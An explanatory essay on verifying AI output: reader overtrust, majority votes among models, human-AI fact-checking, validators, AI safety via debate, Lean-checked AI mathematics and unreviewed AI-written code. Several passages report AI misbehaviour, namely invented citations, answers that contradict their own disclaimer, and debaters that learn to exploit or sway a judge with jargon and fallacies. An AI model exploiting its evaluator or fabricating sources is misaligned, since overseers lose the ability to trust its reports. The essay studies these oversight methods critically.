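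One of the trick prompts asked about changes introduced by a UNESCO charter on AI education that doesn't exist. Gemini correctly said there was no such charter but then listed changes anyway, and none of the evaluators reported this. Readers who see an honest first sentence may check the rest less carefully, even when it contradicts that sentence.

This is weak evidence about ordinary readers, because the evaluators were researchers on the team and the study didn't vary the length of an answer while keeping its content the same. But they were academics who knew they were looking for errors, so they should have been harder to fool than most people. Oliveira and colleagues also cite Steyvers and colleagues (2025), who found that longer answers increased users' confidence even when they were less accurate. If Forum AI is right that the most professional-looking news answers contain the most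 errors, readers who judge answers by how professional they look will do worse than readers who ignore appearance.

Having access to AI can also make people check less. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) mentions a 2024 study in which people answering medical questions checked fewer facts and did worse when they had access to AI.

### What scientists check in answers about their own papers

Experts don't necessarily check everything they could. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists and engineers, recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center, to evaluate answers about papers they had written. The participants had 10 to 45 years of research experience. Each wrote 12 questions about three of their papers, then thought aloud while reading the answers for the first time.

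All ten noticed places where the AI had misunderstood a paper. One had asked what a diffractive optic is, and objected that the answer listed reflection, refraction and absorption as well as diffraction. Such a device works only by diffraction. A layperson would probably have been impressed by how technical the answer was.

But only one of the ten deliberately checked whether the citations were correct. Another noticed a faulty citation by chance, because the error was in the expert's own name. Checking a citation takes no expertise, and these experts knew the papers better than anyone, so they missed the errors because they didn't look for them. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suspect the experts didn't know how often models invent citations and had too little time in a two-hour session.

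The researchers then gave the experts a checklist of 34 questions based on errors the system had made before. With it, eight experts found faulty citations, according to the paper's table, though the text names only five. Part of the improvement may have come from looking at the answers a second time, since everyone had already evaluated them without the checklist. The study is also small, and its system ran on Mixtral, an older open model that probably invented more citations than current ones do.

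The checklist seems to have worked better than the guidance given to the 106 freelancers, plausibly because people who had studied the system's errors wrote it. It directed the experts to something specific they could check in a minute, while a freelancer researching an exception to the hearsay rule might need an hour and still misunderstand it. But a checklist helps people find only the kinds of error somebody has already noticed, and even these experts found 34 questions tiring.

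## AI systems checking AI answers: polls of models and assisted fact-checkers

The guidance that GPT-4 wrote for the 106 freelancers didn't help them check its answers, but other models might not make the same mistakes. The simplest method is to ask several models the same question, or ask one model several times, and take the most common answer.

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether such polls make answers more truthful. (The version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, is titled *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*.) They polled five open models from three families, with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters. Every question had two possible answers. One hundred questions were factual, 100 asked whether an everyday scenario made sense, 100 concerned events after the models' training data ended, and 35 came from Humanity's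 Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard expert questions.

Each model answered each question 25 times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary. The researchers pooled either one model's 25 answers or all 125. They tried taking a simple majority, taking the most confident answer, weighting each vote by its stated confidence, and weighting it by its answer's predicted popularity. They also tried the "surprisingly popular" method, which picks the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted. Suppose 80% of people think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and 20% know that it isn't. If people predict, on average, that 92% will say yes, then "no" gets 20% of the vote instead of the predicted 8%, and the method correctly picks it.

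None of the five methods consistently beat a single answer. On the factual questions, the largest model was right 69.9% of the time, whether it answered once or by majority vote. The models' stated confidence was also a poor guide. The models were much better at predicting what other models would answer than at telling whether an answer was true.

### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose five voters answer a two-choice question. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

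$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 = 0.837$$

or about 84%. If the five always make the same errors, the vote adds nothing, and the majority is right 70% of the time. On a common misconception, where each voter is right only 40% of the time, voting makes matters worse even if the voters are independent. The same formula then gives 32%.

Real sets of questions contain both kinds. Suppose each voter is right 90% of the time on 60 questions and 40% of the time on another 40, so the average is again 70%. A vote of five would be right 72% of the time, but a vote of 25 only 66%. The extra votes make the majority more likely to be right on the first 60 questions and more likely to be wrong on the other 40.

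Something similar seems to have happened in the experiment. If each of the largest model's answers had an independent 70% chance of being right, its majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time. But the models mostly gave the same answer each time. Across all models and tests, raising the randomness changed the majority answer in only 2.9% of cases.

### Wrong answers that models share

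Polling different models helps only if they make different errors. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also looked at mathematics problems with many possible answers. When more than one model got a problem wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Models probably learn many of the same errors from the same text, but that can't be the whole explanation, because some pairs still agreed more often than chance would predict when the researchers showed them strings of random characters and told them to pick A, B, C or D. The paper also cites a 2025 finding by Goel and colleagues that errors become more alike as models become more capable. If so, polls may become less useful as models improve. Hron and colleagues reported that errors are also harder for detectors to find in larger models.

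Only one of the four tests, however, is informative about ordinary questions. On future events, the models were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing, and pooling guesses can't improve on that. On the HLE questions, single answers were right only 10% to 28% of the time, well below chance. HLE's creators had rejected questions that leading models could answer. A yes-or-no question passes that filter only if models tend to get it wrong, so polling models on such questions is almost bound to fail.

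The scores for everyday scenarios look like a mistake. For three of the four models listed, the majority answer was right much less often (28% to 41%) than the average single answer (52% to 65%). A gap that large would require many close votes, but the majorities hardly ever changed. That leaves the factual questions, where voting added six points for one model and at most two for the others. With only 100 questions, even the six-point gain could be due to chance.

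Two-choice questions are in one respect the least favourable case for polling, because all the voters who are wrong choose the same option, though Denisov-Blanch and colleagues consider them the most favourable. On an open question, wrong votes can split among several answers, so a right answer can win with 40% of the vote. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that a vote among independently trained models can pick out right answers to reasoning problems better than a program trained to score each step, if the models' errors differ enough.

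Models' mistakes on legal questions may be too similar for a majority vote to help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. The paper takes this as a sign that the models collectively know the answers, but if each question had four options, 15 models guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7% of the time.

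A poll can still help find errors, because when two models disagree, at least one must be wrong. The summary of the ICML version suggests using polls to flag questions that need more checking, for instance by a person. Google DeepMind had already tried a similar system.

### Sending the doubtful answers to people

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested fact-checking on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations and rated the sentence as accurate or inaccurate. It did this 50 times per sentence, then took the most common rating as its verdict and the share of runs that gave that rating as its confidence. Although this was a poll of a single model, agreement here was a fairly good guide to accuracy, probably because each run looked for evidence instead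 of relying on stored knowledge.

Freelancers used the web to rate the same sentences. When 62% or fewer of the AI's runs agreed on a rating, the researchers replaced it with the majority rating of several people.

| Ratings used | Right on all 1,918 sentences | Right on the 280 doubtful ones |
|---|---|---|
| People, by majority | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| AI, but people for the doubtful sentences | 89.3% | 71.3% |
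| The same, with people shown the AI's evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

People were worse than the AI overall but better on the sentences it was unsure about, so the combination beat either alone.

By a rough calculation, the best combination reduced wrong ratings from 236 to 167. About three quarters of those 167 were on sentences that no person checked, because the AI's runs had agreed. Having people check only the doubtful cases is efficient, but it doesn't correct the errors on which the AI's runs agree.

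There may be less to gain on other tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), combining human and AI judgements added only 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy. People were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9% of items, so even a perfect method of choosing between their answers would have added at most 8.9 points.

### Why evidence helped and verdicts misled

Jain and colleagues divided raters into ten groups to find out what an AI assistant should display. One group got no help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's work. On the 280 doubtful sentences, individual raters were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% when they saw the search results and selected quotations. No other display led to a statistically significant improvement.

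Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict as well did very well when the verdict was right, agreeing with it about 85% of the time. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters without help. Evidence alone raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had rated correctly, and did no harm on the others (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). (These figures imply that raters without help were right about 67% of the time overall, not 69.3%, so one of the numbers is probably wrong.)

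The AI's verdicts on these sentences were right only about 60% of the time, so a rater who always followed them would have done worse than one who never saw them. A quotation, like the passages in the earlier experiment with documents, lets the rater judge for herself, so it can help even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

The rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may overstate the benefit of evidence, because some of the raters who saw it had taken part in earlier rounds and so had more practice than the comparison group. In a later round, raters without help were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first round. Evidence no longer made a significant difference on the doubtful sentences, and showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made raters significantly less accurate. Combining the ratings by confidence still worked, reaching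 90.3% accuracy.

Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which makes the results look a little better than they are. The answer key also came from human ratings that the researchers considered high-quality, so the study can't measure how well any of these methods work on sentences that careful people get wrong.

### AI validators on unsolved questions

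Nie, Liu and colleagues went further in *UQ* (August 2025) and used questions with no answer key. They released 500 questions that had gone unanswered for at least two years on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Leading models tried to answer them, and other AI systems, called validators, screened the answers.

The main validator first guesses the question from the answer and compares its guess with the real question. It then looks for factual and logical errors, and finally judges whether the answer is correct and complete. It repeats each check and rejects the answer unless all verdicts are positive.

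The validator passed answers to 144 of the questions. People could check 91 of these and confirmed ten, six of them in mathematics, so about 89% of the checked answers were wrong. The wrong answers often cited references that don't exist, which the validator missed, although looking up the titles would have exposed many of them.

A validator can catch nearly all wrong answers and still accept more wrong answers than right ones. Nie and colleagues tested their validators on 500 answers to HLE questions with known solutions. Their percentages imply that only about 65 of the answers were right. The most precise validator, which required two models to agree, accepted about 40 answers, of which 16 were right. It let through only 24 of the 435 wrong answers, so it caught about 94% of them. But its residual error, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was 60%, because few answers were right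 to begin with and it rejected three quarters of those. A program that rejected everything would have judged 87% of the answers correctly, slightly more than this validator did (85.4%).

If only three in 100 answers to the unsolved questions were right, a validator of the same quality would leave about 88% of accepted answers wrong, close to the share that people found. The screening still helped reviewers find ten answers to questions that had gone unanswered for years. Newer models should give right answers more often, so a smaller share of accepted answers would be wrong even if the validator did not improve.

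Adding more validators didn't reliably help. When five models voted on the HLE answers, 18% of the answers the majority accepted were right, compared with 22% for OpenAI's o3 alone with the same instructions. The weaker models had outvoted the best one. Requiring all five to agree raised that share to 25%. Simple validators also overrated answers from their own model or from others by the same company, although the three-stage method with o3 largely removed this bias.

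### AI judges calibrated to experts

Another approach is to teach an AI judge the standards that experts use. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI, the company behind the study of chatbots' news answers, does this. The company interviews senior experts about how they evaluate particular answers and turns their reasoning into written rules. Other experts use these rules to label examples, and the company adjusts an AI judge until the judge's labels match the experts' as closely as possible.

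One AI judge sorts cited sources into six types, such as scholarly or commercial, and flags state-controlled outlets. The researchers compared its labels with experts' labels on about 150 new examples, using the F1 score, which combines the share of a judge's labels that are right with the share of cases it finds. It scored 0.81 out of 1 for source type and 0.97 for state control. A second judge, which decides whether an answer is politically neutral, scored 0.86.

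Two AI coding agents did much worse than the calibrated judge at spotting poor sources. They had a minimal description of the task, without the experts' rules, and invented their own rating scales. Agreement with the experts, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.79 for the calibrated judge, 0.30 for Codex and 0.03 for Claude Code. Goldfarb and colleagues suggest that expert judgement contains unspoken distinctions that a capable model can't work out for itself. But the agents couldn't have known what these experts counted as a poor source, and giving them the written rules would have been a fairer test.

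Forum AI hasn't yet validated a judge for factual accuracy, which is harder because the judge must extract and verify each claim. If the company used these judges for its study of news answers, its finding about state-controlled media is better supported than its finding about factual errors. Calibration also can't make a judge more accurate than the consensus it imitates. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a different panel of experts might have set different standards.

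### Two systems arguing before a judge

In a debate, a second AI system would have supplied the opposing argument that one of the 106 freelancers couldn't find on the hearsay question. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this method in 2018. Two equally capable systems defend opposite answers and criticise each other's arguments, and a judge who knows less than either decides which answer is right. Each system has a strong incentive to point out flaws in its opponent's argument, so the judge doesn't have to find them, even when the argument is long.

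The first experiments with AI debate were discouraging. In a 2022 study described by Quanta Magazine, people who received AI-written arguments for different answers did no better on a difficult multiple-choice test than people who didn't. Results improved when the debaters knew something the judge didn't. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had AI systems debate questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate. The debaters could quote the story, which gave the judges solid evidence. When Kenton and colleagues used AI judges that year and removed the debaters' information advantage, debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer directly.

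*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19 and the climate, subjects on which people may already hold strong views. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, more often than after hearing from a single AI adviser. AI judges did about as well, and those told to play people with particular backgrounds did better (up to 78.5%).

Carro, Mester and colleagues published the latest results in October 2026, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people for several experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. In the main one, each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The share of people who were right rose from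 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, people questioned a single adviser that argued for one statement, whether or not it was true, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

This is weaker evidence for debate than it looks. The percentages are consistent with groups of only 92 and 80 people. The debate group started well below 50%, so even people who chose again at random would have improved. Its final score was not significantly better than chance or than the other group's score. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

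People were most accurate when several of them judged a debate and the researchers weighted their votes, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Voting didn't significantly help AI judges, as one would expect if they make the same errors. With single AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance.

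### Is the truth easier to defend?

Debate can improve judgements only if the debater with the right answer tends to win. According to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, debate's central assumption is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. There is some evidence for this. When Khan and colleagues selected for more persuasive debaters, judges became more accurate, so persuasive skill evidently helped the truthful side more. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* also found that, on questions of opinion, models argued more persuasively for positions they held.

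The assumption fails if judges respond to style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In some versions, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to add jargon, logical fallacies or extra length, or to keep returning to the first facts presented. These tricks shifted verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether it was right or wrong. If judges would otherwise pick the culprit 60% of the time, and only the false side used the tricks, they would pick the culprit about 51% of the time.

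Liu and colleagues left the other side's speeches unchanged, though, so the opponent had no chance to expose the tricks, as it is supposed to in a debate. They also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges and had turned none the other way. All the debates were about the same four stories. The experiment is good evidence that judges can be manipulated, but it doesn't show whether a competent opponent could prevent it.

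An honest opponent may also be unable to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) analyses a debater that breaks a problem into many smaller ones and answers all but one correctly, so that neither side can feasibly tell which answer is wrong. Suppose there are 100 answers and the opponent is sure that the conclusion is false. If it has to challenge a single answer, it has a 1% chance of picking the wrong one, and otherwise the judge sees it attack a correct one. The paper instead has the opponent estimate how likely each answer is to be correct. It proves that this limits what a dishonest debater can gain, but only under certain mathematical assumptions.

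Showing people opposing arguments can also fail to make their judgments more accurate. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, one group saw two AI fact-checks of each sentence, one arguing that it was accurate and the other that it wasn't. These raters didn't adopt the AI's errors, but they were no more accurate than raters without help. The display had twice as much text as any other, so many raters may have ignored it, and nobody had trained the model to argue both sides.

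Debate is ultimately meant to train models, and that training rewards them for exploiting whatever sways the judge. Carro and colleagues cite two early attempts from 2026. Kenton and colleagues found that training with debate led to less exploitation of the reward than ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback. Wells and colleagues trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker AI model as judge. Accuracy rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

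## Machine-written mathematics and code: more output than people can review

A proof assistant is much harder to exploit than an AI judge, because it checks every step of a formal proof. In October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers at once, but fewer than half of the main results had passed such a check.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

To find the factors of 8051, you can try dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The first prime that works is 83, the 23rd you try, and the division gives 97. Someone who is given the answer only has to multiply 83 by 97 to check it. The difference grows with larger numbers. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in any practical amount of time.

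This is the best case for the person in the worried argument, because she can check an answer she could never have found. But this works only if the answer comes with something to check. If the answer is that 8053 is prime, there are no factors to multiply, and by the same simple method she would have to try all 24 primes up to 89.

A proof is supposed to let people check a mathematical claim, but research papers leave out steps that specialists can fill in, and filling them in can take days. In February 2026, OpenAI shared its attempts at ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions* and acknowledged that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

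### What a proof assistant checks

In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language. Each step must follow by fixed logical rules from theorems already proved, definitions and axioms. A small program called the kernel checks the steps and rejects the proof if any fails. A tired reader may miss the lost minus sign in a proof that goes from *x* + 5 = 2 to *x* = 3, but the kernel rejects it because no rule leads from the first equation to the second. Lean can also list the axioms a proof uses, and it reports any gap the author has marked as still to be filled.

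The kernel can't tell whether the theorem is the one people wanted. Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, and the twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many such pairs. Suppose someone formalises it like this:

$$\text{For every } n \text{ there are primes } p > n \text{ and } q > n \text{ with } q - p \leq 2.$$

The proof takes two lines. Euclid showed that there is always a prime larger than *n*, so let *p* be one, and let *q* be the same prime. Then *q* − *p* is 0, which is less than 2. Lean would rightly accept this proof, but the theorem doesn't establish anything about twin primes, because it allows *p* and *q* to be the same prime.

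The correct condition is *q* = *p* + 2. Adding a requirement that *p* and *q* differ doesn't fix the statement, because Lean returns 0 when it subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one. For example, 11 − 13 is 0 in Lean, so any two different primes satisfy the amended condition if *p* is the larger. To spot the mistake, a reviewer has to know both what the conjecture means and how Lean handles subtraction.

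A formal theorem can also contain an assumption that the announcement leaves out. In the worst case, the assumptions contradict each other, and then any statement can be proved from them. So people still have to read the theorem and the definitions it uses, although they no longer have to check the proof. For a long paper, that may reduce the reading from a hundred pages to a few.

People also have to judge whether a result is new, important and properly credited. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) describes a 249-page document, published by OpenAI on 1 August 2026, that contains ten results, each with a formal proof. Lean could not check whether the results credited earlier work, and experts who read the document told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

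### The Navier–Stokes claim

On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids such as water and air. The problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, for instance by reaching infinite velocity in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution.

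The proof, by an unreleased AI system, describes a flow that does break down. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, the flow is a vortex that spirals towards a central point and speeds up as it shrinks, while its total energy remains finite. OpenAI, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), reports that AI agents reached the proof about 88 hours after it launched them, and that GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to formalise and verify the proof in Lean.

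The formal check therefore took about a fifth as long as the discovery, but readers still need to know which statement was proved. The Clay Institute's official description lists four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one of them would count as a solution. Statements A and B say that a smooth flow with no external force always stays smooth. Statements C and D say that some smooth flow breaks down under some smooth external force. Mint reports that OpenAI claims to have proved C and D, with a construction that includes an external force. The rules allow this, but if the force isn't zero, the proof doesn't settle whether a flow can break down without one, though many readers of the headlines will have assumed it does.

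Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the Clay Institute said the problem had "apparently" been solved, but that experts still had to verify the proof, which takes a long time under the institute's rules. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had worked on the problem for almost a year, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this, and a formal proof cannot help settle the dispute.

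### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of results (Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*). A family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The claimed results include proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis (IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*). The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that the Riemann result would be "an instant Fields Medal" if a human had proved it (Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*).

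About 42% of the main results have a formal proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, about 156 have a formal proof and 216 do not. In August, all ten results had formal proofs. So in two months the number of formal proofs rose about fifteenfold, while the share of results with one fell from 100% to about 42%. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a formal proof might have problems.

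OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying assumptions.

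Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI as saying that an internal audit found them, whereas Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error. If OpenAI could find the error within a day of publishing, it could probably have found it beforehand. Alex Townsend of Cornell University told Retraction Watch that the company should have released the manuscripts with Lean proofs first.

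Much of the rest was still awaiting review in late November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Mediafax reports that the group of mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release said its involvement did not validate the results, although Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* described them as "confirmed" by the group.

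### How much do the few known errors tell us?

thezvi argues that the model must be fairly good at checking its own work, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and they have found few. That is some evidence, but it depends on how much they have read. Suppose that 40 of the manuscripts contain a serious error, that specialists have read a tenth of the manuscripts closely, and that they catch three quarters of the errors in those. They would then have found three.

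A referee who spent two weeks on each manuscript, which would be quick for a difficult paper, would need nearly 28 years to review all 722. The average result took ChatGPT Pro the equivalent of about three hours of thinking. OpenAI had to supply a guide of about 40 pages to the collection, and one mathematician found even the list of summaries overwhelming. Number theorist Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae.

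The writing makes review even slower. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. But Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

Asking another AI model is quicker, but its answer is hard to interpret. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the prominent results. The reply described it as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*. Claimed breakthroughs on famous problems have nearly always been wrong, so a model that relies on plausibility would reject a genuine one too.

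The problems the model failed to solve would be more informative. OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. According to thezvi, the prompt told it to present a full solution even if the problem was open, which gave it little encouragement to abstain. Suppose it found 350 real proofs and wrote flawed ones for the other 3,650 problems. A filter that caught 99% of the flawed proofs would let through about 37, or nearly a tenth of accepted proofs. If the model instead said it had no proof for most of the 3,650, there would be far fewer flawed proofs to catch. Sutherland has called on OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems. If OpenAI also published what the model wrote about them, outsiders could see how often it offered a flawed proof.

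Sutherland also advises treating the claim that a single AI agent solved these problems from one prompt as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate its results. Anyone with the right expertise can still check whether the proofs are correct without knowing how they were found.

Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that, in a sample of preprints (papers posted before peer review), the share acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. About 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Most of these papers will need review from the same pool of referees.

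### Code that no person has reviewed

Software developers have dealt with a similar surge in output for longer. In most teams, a colleague reviews a developer's proposed code change before the team merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company through what the paper's subtitle calls a "2x mandate". AI came to write about 90% of the changes, and the number of changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of developers reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

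The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its starting level. People therefore reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold. Meanwhile, the share of changes that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, and the company began to approve some changes automatically.

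The reviews that people still did weren't obviously careless. After adjusting for author, month and size, the study found that reviewers left about 9% more comments on AI-written changes than on others, and that the AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. The team merged the same share of both kinds, although the typical AI-written change was longer (66 lines, compared with 41).

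Equal merge rates could mean that AI-written code is as good as human code, or that reviewers miss more faults in AI-written code. A merge shows only that a person or program accepted the change.

Another common measure is the revert rate, the share of merged changes that developers later undo. Developers undo a change only if they notice something wrong with it, so the rate can stay flat as output rises even if more faults go unnoticed. Suppose 4% of merged changes are faulty and developers notice and undo half of those, for a revert rate of 2%. If the faulty share doubles to 8% and developers, with much more code to watch, notice only a quarter of the faults, the revert rate is still 2%, but the share of changes with an unnoticed fault has tripled from 2% to 6%. With 3.1 times as many changes, there are more than nine times as many unnoticed faults.

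Revert rates miss other faults too. Developers often fix a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one, and a security hole can go unnoticed until an attacker finds it. Recent changes have also had less time for their faults to show up. To find out whether review still works, a company could ask experienced engineers to closely examine a random sample of merged changes, or it could plant faults and count how many of them reviewers catch.

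Review has declined less uniformly in public projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so it probably comes from a small number of people who submit many changes. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

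*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that, in the open-source projects it studied, AI-assisted changes from people who didn't know the project well were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. Most of the AI-assisted changes had no explicit review.

### Cheaper production, costly verification

The economist Christian Catalini and colleagues argue that AI is lowering the cost of producing work faster than the cost of verifying it. Suppose a consultant needs 40 hours to write a report and another 4 to check it. Skipping the check would let her produce only 10% more reports, so it is hardly worth the risk. If AI cuts the writing to one hour, a checked report takes five hours, and skipping the check lets her produce five times as many. Checking is no harder than before, but it is now most of the work. If her clients can't tell whether a report has been checked, a competitor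 who skips the check can also charge much less.

The 722 manuscripts and the company whose reviewers couldn't keep up both fit this argument well. But the work needed for verification can also fall quickly. GPT-6 Astra formalised and checked the Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours, and OpenAI plans to add more Lean proofs to its collection. If formalising takes little enough work, referees will mainly need to read the theorems, not the proofs. In code, automated tests provide some of the same checking, though only for the cases somebody thought to test.

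The argument also does little to show how much verification is worthwhile. Lijo's worker, who checks drafts only as long as that saves time on average, rightly checks less as the model improves. When mistakes are easy to undo, checking one report in twenty may be enough.

Nobody has to publish everything a model produces. OpenAI could have followed Townsend's suggestion and released the formally verified manuscripts first, which would have spared the referees much of the initial work. A journal could require a Lean proof with every AI-written paper, and a client could make the consultant pay for errors. Rules like these would shift the work of checking to the producer, who can often do it with less effort because she knows how she arrived at the result.

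### Answers that come with nothing to check

No quick calculation, like multiplying 83 by 97, can check a long-range forecast. If a model assigns an 80% chance to a certain technology being in wide use by 2045, nobody can compare the forecast with the outcome until then. Even then, a single outcome is little evidence of the model's accuracy, because about one in five of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 80% likely won't happen. By a rough calculation, you would need the outcomes of about 150 independent forecasts to tell whether such events happen 80% of the time or only 70%. By the time anyone has that many outcomes for forecasts about the 2040s, the model will be long out of use.

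Short-range forecasts are easier to score, since a model can make hundreds about next month and be tested on all of them. But a good record of forecasting next month's inflation is weak evidence that a model can forecast the economy in 20 years, when different causes matter.

Waiting may not help with strategic advice either. A company that moves its factory on a model's advice can't see what would have happened if it had stayed, so it can't tell whether its profits would have risen anyway. Companies make too few such decisions under similar conditions to average out luck the way a medical trial does. Good advice can also look wrong in hindsight, as when a government acts on a warning and prevents the predicted crisis.

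People may also disagree about what the advice should achieve. Two directors can accept the same figures and still disagree about whether to move the factory, because one puts more weight on the jobs that would be lost. A proof assistant can't help here because there is no agreed theorem for it to check.

A reader can still check parts of such an answer, for example by looking up the wage figures in a plan for the factory, redoing the sums and asking whether the model has left out transport costs. These checks would catch many errors, but a plan can pass them all and still be bad, because the recommendation depends mostly on judgements about how competitors, customers and governments will behave.
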